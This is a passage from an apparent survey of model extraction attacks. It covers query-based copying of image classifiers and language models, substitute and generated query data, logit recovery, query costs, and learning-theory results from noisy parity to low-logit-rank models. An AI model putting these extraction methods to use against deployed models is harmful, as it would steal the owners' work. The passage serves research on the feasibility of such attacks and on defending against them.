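Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tested ordinary networks with several kinds of substitute data. Their CIFAR-10 target classified 95.5% of test images correctly. They queried it with images from other collections, trained copies on the answers, and tested the copies on CIFAR-10.

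| Images sent to the target | Best accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: photographs in 100 other classes | 93.5% |
| SVHN: house numbers photographed from the street | 66.6% |
| MNIST: handwritten digits in black and white | 37.2% |

CIFAR-100 works so well partly because both CIFAR collections come from the same larger set of web images. Truong and colleagues also blended real CIFAR-10 images with images from the other collections, and the copy's accuracy fell as the blend moved away from CIFAR-10. They suggest that, for complex tasks, extraction with a good substitute data set may cost nearly as much as training from scratch, which is close to the position of Shafran and colleagues. (Papernot is an author of both papers.)

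By contrast, when the target was trained on the house numbers, querying it with completely random inputs still produced a copy that was over 84% accurate. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of recognising digits. The need for in-distribution data therefore seems to depend on the task, and an easy task may need hardly any.

A more recent extraction experiment, reported in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, supports the pessimistic half of these results. It used badly mismatched data, and the copy was only 34.69% accurate, compared with 85.72% for the target, even though the attacker received full probabilities. The survey concludes that such attacks can still recover meaningful behaviour. That may be true, but a classifier that mislabels about two images in three would have little commercial value.

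Deciding what counts as foreign data can be complicated. Orekondy (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried to copy complex image classifiers while assuming little about the target, choosing queries from a pool of images. Researchers who followed this approach have generally used large public collections, which can overlap with the target's subject. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found that some researchers remove the shared classes from the attacker's pool, while others report the overlap and leave it in. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a real attacker might also benefit from accidental overlap. This is reasonable, but an attack described as working with unrelated data may then owe part of its success to related data.

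### Attacks that invent their inputs

An attacker who lacks suitable data can try to generate it. The data-free method of Truong and colleagues trains the copy alongside a second network, a generator that turns random numbers into images. Each round of training has two stages.

1. The generator produces images, and the attacker compares the target's answers with the copy's. The attacker then adjusts the generator so that its images provoke more disagreement.
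2. The generator produces fresh images, and the attacker adjusts the copy so that it disagrees with the target less.

The generator thus keeps trying to produce images that the copy still gets wrong. To adjust the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes when the image changes slightly, but cannot compute this without seeing inside the target. Truong and colleagues estimate it by shifting the image a little in a random direction and querying again. More directions give a better estimate but leave fewer queries for training the copy. With one direction per image, 71% of the queries train the copy, and with ten, 31% do. Reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten, despite the better estimate.

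The method also depends on recovering the logits, which the probabilities determine only up to an additive constant. In the networks Truong and colleagues examined, the logits averaged almost exactly zero, so the attacker can estimate them by taking the logarithms of the probabilities and subtracting their mean. Without this correction, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 73.2%.

Reaching 88.1% took 20 million queries, and another 10 million raised the figure only to 89.9%. The simpler house-number target needed 2 million queries for a copy that was 95.2% accurate, one percentage point below the target. These totals exclude the queries spent finding good settings for the attack, and Truong and colleagues warn that the results may be sensitive to those settings. For CIFAR-10, an attacker who pays for 20 million answers gets a worse copy than one who downloads CIFAR-100 and sends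 its images as queries.

Later methods need fewer queries, but still enough that the operator of a metered service would find them hard to overlook. On a CIFAR-100 target that returned full probabilities, *CaBaGe* (2024) needed 2.43 million queries to match the final accuracy of the best earlier method. That was about a quarter as many as the earlier method used. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, it needed 6.32 million. If labels for CIFAR-100 also cost 2,400 dollars, the 2.43 million queries would cost the same at about a tenth of a cent each.

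Another approach uses a generator that someone else has already trained. A new generator produces noise at first, so the attacker gets thousands of useless answers before its images resemble anything. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, avoid this by searching the possible outputs of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, for pictures that are hard for the target to classify. They also query small variations on each picture so that the copy learns the shape of the target's decision boundary nearby. With 2,000 queries they reached 52.1% agreement with a house-number classifier, over 16% better than earlier generators with a similar number of queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) also uses generated images, and sends each to the target only once for a hard label.

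An attacker can feasibly make two thousand queries, but a copy that disagrees with the target on almost half of all inputs is a poor one. These attacks also rely on more data than their name suggests. A public image generator has learned from an enormous number of real photographs, which Oliynyk and colleagues describe as a hidden contribution to the attack. The attacker avoids collecting data because somebody else has already collected it. This saves real work for everyday photographs. For medical or industrial images, however, Thesia and Suthar themselves note that there may be no public collection resembling the target's data, and a general-purpose generator may not produce similar images either.

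### Copying a classifier with one photograph

The strongest evidence against the view comes from an experiment that was not designed as an attack. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) studied how much a network can learn from a single picture. They cut one large photograph, such as one of a busy city street, into many patches, which they rotated, stretched and recoloured. They then trained a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce an existing classifier's probabilities on mixtures of these patches. They used no other images to train it.

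On CIFAR-10 the copy reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for a network trained the same way on the classifier's answers to the full set of real images. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 73.8% and 78.1%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a copy trained on patches of the city scene reached 69.0%, compared with 69.5% for the original. Almost none of those classes appear in the photograph, but the copy still developed units that respond to pandas.

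Asano and Saeed's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attacker must already hold in-distribution data. A street scene is not a sample of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and anyone can photograph one. An ordinary network's answers about patches of wall and pavement evidently carry information about cats, probably because the network computes every answer from the same internal features, whether or not the input is sensible. The hybrid target of Shafran and colleagues removes this connection. The two results are therefore compatible, since an attacker is not guaranteed to learn from irrelevant inputs, but many real networks seem to allow it.

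But the copy's accuracy depended on the picture and the networks used. Pictures dense with detail worked best. From an image of random noise, the copy reached 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on CIFAR-100, and it learned nothing on ImageNet. For one pair of older architectures, the copy of a CIFAR-100 classifier reached only 58.7% from a single image, against 71.2% from the real data.

The experiment also used a very large number of queries in place of data. Each training step feeds the same freshly mixed patches to the copy and the original, so an attacker would have to buy new answers every time. The smaller experiments made 1,000 passes through the patches. If there were as many patches as CIFAR-10 has training images (50,000), that would require 50 million answers, and 2,400 dollars would cover them only if each cost less than 0.00005 dollars. The number of queries would not matter to an attacker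 who has the target on a phone, where answers are free. An attacker who pays for each answer would do better to pay people to label real images, if they are available.

### Answers that are worth more than a label

A classifier's probabilities contain more information than a person's label, and the cost comparison doesn't account for this. If a classifier returns 70% for "cat" and 25% for "dog", the attacker also learns that this cat looks somewhat like a dog. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) mathematically analyses the advantage of such answers over hard labels.

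Asano and Saeed measured the difference by training their copies only on patches of one image. The figures are the copies' accuracy after that training.

| Answer available to the copy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 93.3% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| Top five classes only | 93.0% | 64.7% | – |
| Hard label | 91.9% | 60.8% | 43.8% |

The probabilities hardly matter with ten classes, but with a thousand they make the difference between a nearly perfect substitute and a poor one. This may be because a label leaves out far more about the other likely classes when there are a thousand.

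Probabilities may also allow the attacker to use a smaller model. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that small networks reach higher accuracy when they learn from a teacher's probabilities than from hard labels, and gives a theoretical explanation of why far fewer units can be enough.

If richer answers make 3,000 images as useful as 60,000, the attacker saves on collecting images as well as labelling them. The claim that extraction saves only on labelling is then too strong, although the attacker still needs the 3,000 images.

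Extraction can also save training time. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) reports an attack on a large model for analysing graphs, which are networks of linked items. The target had 128 million parameters and took 56 hours to train on a graphics processor. The attackers trained a copy with 11 million parameters in about five minutes, 0.15% of the time, and it kept high fidelity. Each answer from the target was an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents an input internally, and the copy only had to learn to predict those lists. Someone training a model of that kind from scratch would not have such answers to learn from. In this case the attackers obtained the result of a long training run, which is hard to describe as labelling.

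### When the labels are the expensive part

Even if extraction saves an attacker only the cost of labels, that saving can be large. A stranger's opinion on whether a picture shows a ship may cost four cents, but a radiologist's reading of a scan costs more. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues note that gathering and labelling data often requires human experts and can consume considerable resources. At 5 dollars a reading, 60,000 labels would cost 300,000 dollars, and even an attack with 20 million queries would only match that cost at 1.5 cents per query.

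Some labels cannot be bought. The loan classifier learned from applicants who did or did not repay, and a newcomer could get such labels only by lending money for several years and losing some of it. A rival with unprocessed applications could use the incumbent's model to label them within minutes. These labels would be predictions rather than true outcomes, so the copy would inherit the model's errors, but the rival would still skip the slowest and riskiest part of the work.

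In medicine, however, images are often scarce too. A reviewer for MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, objected to an extraction paper that treated 5,000 images as a limited number, because that is large for most medical data sets. Extraction is most attractive to an attacker who has plenty of unlabelled inputs but no cheap way to label them.

The cost argument also applies only to an attacker who wants accuracy. An attacker who wants fidelity can get answers only from the target, so the price of human labels is irrelevant.

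### What comparisons of attacks can now establish

In a 2025 study, Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on attacks that copy the behaviour of image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by the kind of data the attacker starts with, the form of the target's answers, and whether the copy has the same architecture as the target. Zhao and colleagues divide data similarly in their survey, and agree that an attack's effectiveness depends heavily on how close the data is to the target's domain. Oliynyk and colleagues' scheme has 24 combinations. They argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination, but no combination contains more than 11 papers and a quarter contain none.

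This supports the methodological half of Shafran and colleagues' case. If one attack beats another but started with better data, its query policy may not be the reason. The same problem arises when a copy starts from a pre-trained network, which may already have been trained on similar images. Only 18 of the 47 papers report whether the copy started from pre-trained weights. Newer work has begun to control for such differences. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) gives six attacks on language models the same query budget and a shared pool of queries, although two of the six construct their own queries within that budget.

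Data-free attacks that use millions of queries need at least 100 for every example in the target's training set. In the 2025 study, Oliynyk and colleagues do not consider these attacks a practical threat to complex tasks at present. They cite a survey of practitioners in which most deployed models could not be queried by outsiders, and some others allowed fewer than 1,000 or even 100 queries. However, unlimited access was the second most common answer, so some models could be sent millions of queries. Most of the experiments they reviewed relied on real images and used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, rarely more than one per training example.

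Oliynyk and colleagues think the most realistic attacker may be one who has data from the same field as the target's but from a different source, such as another hospital's scans. This case has received the least attention. Collecting data takes this attacker some of the usual effort but not all of it, and the saving depends on how well the two sources match. An attacker who needs only some of the target's classes may also need less. Oliynyk and colleagues cite experiments by Okada and others in which copies of part of a classifier scored higher than full copies made with the same query budget.

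Researchers also lack a good general estimate of what a model costs to build. They can add up the price of queries, but Oliynyk and colleagues note that this leaves out the cost of training the copy and of finding a suitable architecture and settings. They also note that pricing a model built from scratch remains an open problem. The cost is easy to calculate for CIFAR-10 because its images are free to download and anyone can label them, but few companies would keep a model trained on such data secret.

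## The view that queries reach functions that examples cannot

An attacker who chooses the inputs can isolate one part of a function at a time, which random examples seldom allow. For several function classes, this seems to determine whether copying a model is practical.

### Parity with noise

A parity function depends on a secret subset of its *n* input bits. It returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in that subset are ones, and 0 otherwise. A string *y* of *n* bits can represent the subset, with a 1 in the position of each bit that belongs to it. If *n* is 4 and *y* is 1011, only bits 1, 3 and 4 count. The input 1101 has two ones in those positions, so the function returns 0.

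When the labels are correct, random examples are enough to learn a parity function. Each example gives a linear equation in the unknown bits of *y*, using arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Servedio explains that Gaussian elimination solves such a system in polynomial time by adding equations together to cancel unknowns.

In the noisy version, each label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half, and elimination fails because adding equations also adds noise. With *y* = 1011, the examples 1101 (label 0) and 0101 (label 1) add up to 1000 with label 1, which gives the first bit of *y*. If each label is right 90% of the time, the sum is right only 82% of the time. A sum of ten labels is right about 55% of the time, and a sum of 50 labels is right 50.0007% of the time. With hundreds of input bits, elimination usually has to combine more than 50 examples, so the resulting label is right almost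 exactly half the time.

The learner also cannot improve a guess gradually, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess at *y* with one wrong bit therefore fits the examples no better than a guess with many. Trying every possible *y* is easy with 4 bits, which allow 16 candidates, but infeasible with 200. For any fixed noise rate, a number of examples proportional to *n* is enough to identify *y*, so the difficulty is computational. An algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003 is faster than exhaustive search, but its running time is still nearly exponential in *n*.

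Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, describe the hardness of this problem as a standard cryptographic assumption. Their version of the assumption, which is well tested but unproven, is that no polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find a string that matches *y* in more than three quarters of its positions.

A learner with membership queries can ask about each bit separately. In the 4-bit case, the true answers for 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so *y* is 1011. If every query gets fresh noise, the learner can repeat each one and take the majority answer. With 10% noise and five repetitions, each majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, so 20 queries recover all of *y* about 97% of the time. For longer inputs, the repetitions per bit need only grow with the logarithm of *n*.

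Repeating a query doesn't help if the same input always gets the same answer, right or wrong. The learner can instead query a random input, such as 0110, and the same input with its first bit changed, 1110. The two true labels differ exactly when the first bit is in the secret subset. If the noise is independent between inputs, this comparison is right 82% of the time, and a majority vote over many random pairs determines whether the bit is in the subset. When *n* is large, a random sample will hardly ever contain two inputs that differ in a single bit.

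Parity illustrates the advantage of queries for extraction only if the classifier's answers are noisy. An attacker could copy an error-free parity classifier from random examples, so queries would add little. A language model's output is noisy in this way because the model usually draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities.

### Finite automata and the L* algorithm

A finite automaton reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, and its only memory is which of a finite number of states it is in. Suppose a lender reads an applicant's monthly payment record, with P for a payment and M for a missed one, and refuses anyone who has ever missed two in a row. This rule needs only three states: no current miss, one current miss, and permanently refused.

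Angluin's L\* algorithm, from 1987, learns automata by combining membership queries with equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and is either told that it is correct or given a counterexample. A learner could apply the algorithm to the lender's rule.

1. The learner asks about the empty record, P and M. The lender approves all three, so the learner proposes an automaton with one state that approves everybody.
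2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample MM, which the lender refuses.
3. The learner compares the empty record with M. The lender approves both, but adding another M leads to approval in one case and refusal in the other. The two records must therefore lead to different states, and "one more miss" becomes a test for telling states apart.
4. The learner applies this test to every record in its table and finds three distinct rows.

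| Record so far | Verdict now | Verdict after one more miss |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Approve | Approve |
| M | Approve | Refuse |
| MM | Refuse | Refuse |

Adding a P or an M to any of these records gives a record whose row is already in the table. The rows therefore define a complete automaton with three states, and a second equivalence query confirms it. The learner needed the lender's verdict on 11 different records. Servedio reports that, in general, the running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Kearns and Valiant showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn automata from random examples alone.

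Prediction services don't answer equivalence queries, but an attacker can replace each one with a batch of random examples. As with the income threshold, 90 random records are enough to expose an error rate above 5% with 99% confidence. This substitution weakens the guarantee from exact learning to PAC learning. If few applicants miss two payments in a row, the attacker may stop after the first step with a copy that approves everybody. That copy would have high fidelity on ordinary records but omit the lender's only rule.

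### Relevant variables, trees and rules without negation

Suppose a form has 1,000 yes-or-no fields but the decision depends on only three of them. A function that depends on only *k* of its *n* variables is called a *k*-junta. According to Servedio, no known algorithm learns *k*-juntas from random examples under arbitrary distributions faster than brute force, which takes about *n*^*k* steps, or a billion for this form.

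With queries, the attacker starts with two forms that get different verdicts and changes half of the differing fields in one to match the other. The new form's verdict must differ from that of one of the originals, so the attacker keeps that pair and halves again. After about ten queries, the two forms differ in a single field, which must be relevant. The attacker then sets the known relevant fields to each possible combination of values and varies the other fields at random to look for more relevant ones. There are at most 2^*k* combinations, or 8 in this example, and the total time is polynomial in *n* and 2^*k*.

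Queries keep their advantage even when the inputs are uniformly random bits. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, report that algorithms using only statistical queries need time that grows as *n* to a power proportional to *k* to learn *k*-juntas. If parity with noise is hard even when the secret subset is small, no other method based on random examples can do much better, because a parity of *k* bits is a *k*-junta and a fast junta learner that tolerated noise would solve that problem.

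Decision trees show a similar gap under the uniform distribution. Kushilevitz and Mansour found in 1991 that a learner with queries can approximate trees of polynomial size in polynomial time. Their method uses the fact that any function of *n* bits with outputs +1 and −1 is a weighted sum of the 2^*n* parity functions, which are also written with outputs +1 and −1. The squared weights sum to 1, and for a small decision tree, relatively few parities account for nearly all of that total.

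The learner finds these parities by elimination. It divides all parities into those that include the first bit and those that don't, estimates the total squared weight in each group, and discards any group with too little. It then divides the remaining groups by the second bit, and so on. If it discards every group with a total below 0.01, at most 100 groups remain at any stage. To estimate a group's total, the learner compares the function's values on pairs of inputs that differ in the first few bits but share all the others. It uses queries to get these pairs because random examples generally don't include them.

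The value of unnatural inputs is even clearer for rules without negation. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job and a guarantor, or a house, or some other listed combination of advantages. The attacker takes an approved form and removes advantages one at a time, restoring any whose removal causes a refusal. The advantages left at the end are one of the lender's combinations. The attacker then uses equivalence queries, or random examples in their place, to get approved forms that contain none of the combinations found so far.

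Rules with only positive conditions are as hard to learn from random examples alone as rules with negations, because a negated condition can become a new field. For example, the rule "approve if the applicant has a job and no debts" uses only positive conditions if the form has a separate field for "debt-free". In real data, that field is always the opposite of "has debts", but a membership query can set both to yes. Servedio notes that this equivalence no longer holds once learners can make such queries.

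### Cases where queries do not help

Angluin and Kharitonov (1995) showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that queries probably make no difference for general rules of this type, with negations allowed. If some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, then either random examples are enough to learn these rules efficiently, or even queries are not enough.

In their argument, every real input includes a valid digital signature, and the function returns a fixed answer whenever the signature is invalid. A learner that cannot forge signatures gets that answer for every input it invents, so it can learn only from the signed examples it receives. The hybrid target of Shafran and colleagues makes invented inputs useless in a similar way. Angluin and Kharitonov proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some richer classes have no efficient learner even with queries.

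Queries have a further limit in the agnostic setting, where no function in the learner's class matches the target exactly. An attacker who fits a small decision tree to a large neural network is in this setting. As Lange and Qiao recount, Feldman (2009) proved that if queries make a class agnostically learnable under every distribution, random examples do too. For a fixed distribution, such as uniformly random bits, Feldman found a class for which queries help, assuming that one-way functions exist. The first result does not cover targets in the learner's class, where queries can help even under an arbitrary distribution, given cryptographic assumptions.

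An attacker might take a fast algorithm designed for uniform inputs and add a check that the real inputs are suitable. Lange and Qiao studied learners of this kind, which may decline to produce a copy, but any copy they return must be nearly optimal. They proved that if such a learner uses queries and runs in time *t*, some agnostic learner can use random examples from the same distribution and run in time polynomial in *t*.

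In the simplest version of the proof, someone has labelled examples on uniformly random inputs and wants to know whether the labels follow a function in the class or are coin tosses. This person invents a random function, answers all the learner's queries from it, and gives the learner only the examples whose labels match it. If the original labels were coin tosses, the remaining inputs are still uniform, so the learner has to produce a copy, which will be wrong about half the time. If the labels followed a function in the class, the learner either produces an accurate copy or rejects the inputs as unsuitable. The outcome therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though every query answer was random. An efficient way to distinguish them can be turned into an efficient learner from examples.

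For extraction, these results mainly concern attackers who want a guarantee on real inputs. An attacker who can test a copy on real inputs may be satisfied with a good score, without proof that no copy in the class is better.

### Networks with one hidden layer

The algorithms so far concern rules on bits or symbols. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, gave a result for neural networks of the form

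*F*(*x*) = Σᵢ *s*ᵢ max(0, *w*ᵢ·*x* − *b*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over *k* units, each *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1, and the attacker doesn't know any of the weights *w*ᵢ or constants *b*ᵢ. Inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs another one-hidden-layer network whose average squared difference from *F* is at most ε. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in *d*, *k*, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and bounds on the sizes of the weights and constants.

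The algorithm moves along a random straight line through the input space and examines how the output changes. The output is piecewise linear, and its slope changes where a unit switches on or off. The attacker can measure the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input coordinate, by changing the input slightly. If the gradient is (3, 1) just before a unit switches and (5, 0) just after, that unit's weights are (2, −1), up to sign.

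Earlier methods used binary search to find these switches. They compared the slopes at the two ends of an interval with the slope at its midpoint, then continued in a half where the slopes differed. Chen and colleagues show that this can fail with only three units. With one input variable, the units can cancel everywhere except in a narrow interval, where the output rises to a small peak and falls back to zero. The slope is zero at both ends and almost certainly at the midpoint, so the comparison doesn't show which half contains the peak. To find a peak 0.001 wide somewhere between −1 and 1, an attacker may need about 2,000 evenly spaced queries.

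Chen and colleagues therefore divide the line into equal intervals and compare the gradients at the midpoints of neighbouring intervals. They prove that switches lie close together only when they come from a group of nearly identical units, and that a much smaller network can approximate such a group. They then use linear regression to combine the units they have found into a copy of the target. The copy's parameters may differ from the target's. This is unavoidable without further assumptions, because a bounded number of queries cannot distinguish units that are arbitrarily similar.

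In 2021, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for learning all such networks from random examples, even with Gaussian inputs. Existing methods made extra assumptions about the weights or had running times that grew faster than any polynomial in some important quantity. Chen and colleagues cited lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithms as evidence that queries were more powerful than random examples.

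*Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) gave an algorithm that learns these networks from random examples. Its running time is polynomial when the number of units is fixed but grows exponentially with that number. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) showed that, under a standard assumption about lattice problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn networks of polynomial size if the labels contain a little Gaussian noise.

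These results leave open the case of exact labels and a growing number of units. That case matters for the comparison with Chen and colleagues because their attacker receives exact outputs. The hardness result for noisy labels does not settle it, since removing the noise can make an apparently intractable problem easy, as happens with parity.

### Language models with low-rank probabilities

Choosing a language model's openings can help an attacker a lot because some models encode parity with noise. Suppose a model generates four random bits and then a fifth, which is the parity of bits 1, 3 and 4 but is wrong 10% of the time. The table shows how the first two bits affect the probability that the fifth is 1.

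| First two bits | If the next two are 00 | If the next two are 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10% | 90% |
| 01 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 11 | 90% | 10% |

The table has four rows but only two distinct ones, because the opening matters only for whether it makes the count so far odd or even. A full table for 200 bits would have far too many rows to write out, but openings of any given length would still produce at most two distinct rows.

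Liu and Moitra's polynomial-time attack applies to low-rank models. Each opening length has a table with a row for every opening of that length and a column for every complete continuation. The rank *S* is the largest number of linearly independent rows in any of these tables. The attacker's requests for continuations are called conditional queries.

Liu and Moitra's approach generalises L\*, which looks for openings with distinct rows. Their algorithm looks instead for openings whose rows can be combined to produce the others. Kakade and colleagues had introduced conditional queries partly with this generalisation in mind, but their algorithm required an additional property that not every low-rank model has. Liu and Moitra's algorithm does not require it.

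The attacker needs a small spanning set of openings for each position. In the ideal case, every other row is a weighted sum of at most *S* stored rows, with all weights between −1 and 1. The attacker cannot examine every opening, so the algorithm samples many from the model and chooses a spanning set that works for nearly all openings the model is likely to produce. The set may fail for some very rare openings, but the allowed error covers them.

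The rows are also too long to write down. With ten symbols and 20 positions left, each would have 10²⁰ entries. So the algorithm samples continuations from a mixture of the distributions that follow the chosen openings, and keeps only the corresponding columns. With suitable scaling, a polynomial number of columns preserves the distances between weighted sums of the rows.

To generate text, the copy keeps weights that express the current text in terms of the stored openings. It combines their next-symbol probabilities, draws a symbol, and then expresses the longer text in terms of the openings stored for the next position. Small errors in this last step can multiply. Liu and Moitra limit them by replacing the result with a nearby distribution that uses only bounded weights, but with total variation distance, the replacement could be twice as far from the true distribution as the result it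 replaced. Over 30 symbols, repeated doubling would multiply an error by about a billion.

They therefore measure closeness with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions through the logarithms of their probability ratios. Choosing the closest allowed distribution by this measure cannot increase the divergence from any allowed distribution, including the true one. Each step still adds a little error but no longer multiplies the errors from earlier steps. The copy must solve an optimisation problem for every symbol it generates, which takes more computation than updating the weights but needs no more queries to the target.

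### Low rank in the logits

Real language models do not have low-rank probability matrices. The likely continuations of unrelated openings hardly overlap, so the rows for those openings cannot be combined to produce one another. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) therefore uses a matrix of logits.

In this logit matrix, each row again represents an opening, called a history. Each column pairs a further piece of text, called a future, with one possible next token (a word or word fragment). The entry is the token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit of all tokens at that point. A model has logit rank *d* if no such matrix has rank above *d*. Noisy parity still has rank at most 2, because converting the probabilities to logits leaves only two distinct rows. So under the usual hardness assumption, no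 efficient algorithm can learn all models of logit rank at most 2 from samples of their text.

In their earlier paper, Golowich and colleagues found approximately low logit rank in several open models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba. They built matrices from up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, and examined how quickly the sizes of the independent components declined. For OLMo-7b, the size of the *i*-th component fell roughly as *i*^−0.536. If the pattern continues, any decay exponent above 0.5 means that a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error for a matrix of any size. For an untrained copy of OLMo-1b the exponent was about 0.37, so training appears to create the structure.

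The same experiments also show that OLMo's answers to strange inputs, unlike those of the hybrid target, are evidently informative about ordinary ones. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of the futures into nonsense, many of the linear relationships between histories stayed the same. They also generated continuations of 50 ordinary prompts by combining OLMo-1b's answers to nonsense histories, and the results generally reflected the original prompts. To find the right combination, however, they still had to query the model on each prompt followed by nonsense futures.

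An attacker with logit queries can supply any text and receive the logits for the next token. The earlier paper proved that if the logit rank is exactly *d*, the attacker can learn the model to within ε in total variation distance, on average, using time and queries polynomial in *d*, the vocabulary size, the sequence length *T* and 1/ε. The December paper extended this to models whose logits are only close to a low-rank matrix, on average over typical histories and futures.

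The later algorithm starts with a few futures and finds a spanning set of histories for them. It tests this set on fresh text from the target by checking whether the predicted logits match the real ones. If they disagree for some future, the algorithm adds that future and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction in a space of *d* dimensions, so each position can have only about *d* failures, up to logarithmic factors. Once the tests pass, the algorithm can use the collected data to generate text without the target.

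The correction that Liu and Moitra used to control errors does not carry over, because turning logits into probabilities makes the optimisation problem non-convex and possibly intractable. Golowich and colleagues instead recompute the weights for all positions so far whenever the copy generates a token. They do this by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, that requires the weights for successive positions to be consistent and keeps every weight below a fixed limit. This avoids a long chain of multiplications, so the weights cannot grow exponentially.

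The algorithm's queries also stay close to ordinary text. Each consists of pieces from at most two samples of the model's output, with an arbitrary token after each piece, so a guarantee that holds on average over typical histories and futures is enough. The method of Liu and Moitra can make queries that the target would almost never generate, and a model that is approximately low-rank on typical text might behave quite differently on those queries.

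### How far the theorem is from real models

Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, and learned a copy with rank 4,000. When prompted with "Once upon a time", the copy produced a story about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The story is mostly grammatical but makes little sense. The sample shows that the method can capture some of a real model's behaviour, but it does not measure how faithful the copy is.

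They also tested the theorem's main assumption on OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens. They measured the average error of the best approximation to the resulting matrix at ranks from 5 to 500. Matrices with a half or a quarter as many entries gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on sample size. But the error fell only as about *d*^−0.1, where *d* is the rank, so halving it would take roughly 1,000 times the rank.

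The theorem requires an error below *d*^−9.5, and the permitted error also shrinks with the 31st power of the sequence length and the fourth power of the vocabulary size. Ignoring those two factors and constants, the permitted error at rank 500 is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, while the observed error, *d*^−0.1, is about 0.54. A higher rank would not close the gap, because the permitted error shrinks much faster than the observed one.

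The bound on queries is also impractically large. It grows as *T*¹³*d*⁴|Σ|⁴/ε⁴, where |Σ| is the vocabulary size. For *T* = 20 tokens, rank *d* = 500, a vocabulary of 100,000 and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10⁵⁰ queries, even without the logarithmic factors. Proofs of this kind often give bounds far above what an algorithm needs, and the TinyStories experiment was feasible. But the theorem does not currently guarantee that anyone can copy OLMo2-1b, let alone a larger commercial model. Golowich and colleagues call it the first complete learning guarantee for a model that plausibly captures modern language models, but acknowledge the difference in exponents. They do not know whether the requirement has to depend on the rank at all.

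A commercial service may also return only sampled text. An attacker can estimate a token's logit by repeating a query and counting how often the token appears, but the number of repetitions needed grows exponentially with the size of the logits, because very unlikely tokens hardly ever appear. Some services let customers raise the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before sampling. At a high enough temperature, every token appears often enough for the attacker to recover the logits with polynomially many samples. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether efficient learning is possible without control of the temperature. An efficient method with exponentially small error would also learn, from queries alone, certain threshold functions, which return the sign of a weighted sum of a few parities. Golowich and colleagues know of no algorithm that does this.

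## The view that hard functions can stay secret behind an interface

Some functions, including good ciphers, appear to resist extraction even by an attacker who can query them freely. If a model computes such a function, its owner could answer every query truthfully and still keep the function secret.

### Pseudorandom functions

To make a truly random function of *n* bits, someone would toss a coin for every possible input and write the results in a table. Looking up some entries would give no information about the others. But for 128-bit inputs, the table would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ entries.

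A pseudorandom function imitates such a table with a short secret key. A family of these functions contains one function *f*ₛ for each key *s* and must meet two conditions.

1. Anyone who knows *s* can compute *f*ₛ(*x*) quickly for every input *x*.
2. No polynomial-time algorithm that can query a function, but does not have the key, can tell whether it is *f*ₛ for a randomly chosen *s* or a truly random function. Any advantage over guessing must shrink faster than 1/*p*(*n*) for every polynomial *p*.

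Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced these functions in 1984 and published the full paper in 1986. They built them from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random. The construction stretches the key to twice its length, then keeps the left half if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It repeats this with the half it kept and the next input bit until it reaches the end of the input.

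The function stays secret only because finding it takes too much computation. By the bound for finite classes, about 1,900 random examples are enough to single out a 128-bit key whose function has an error of at most 5%, but the attacker would have to find that key among 2¹²⁸ candidates. Servedio notes a similar gap between the examples and the computation needed to learn Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any circuit of polynomial size, but the known algorithm takes exponential time.

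### How a learner would expose the function

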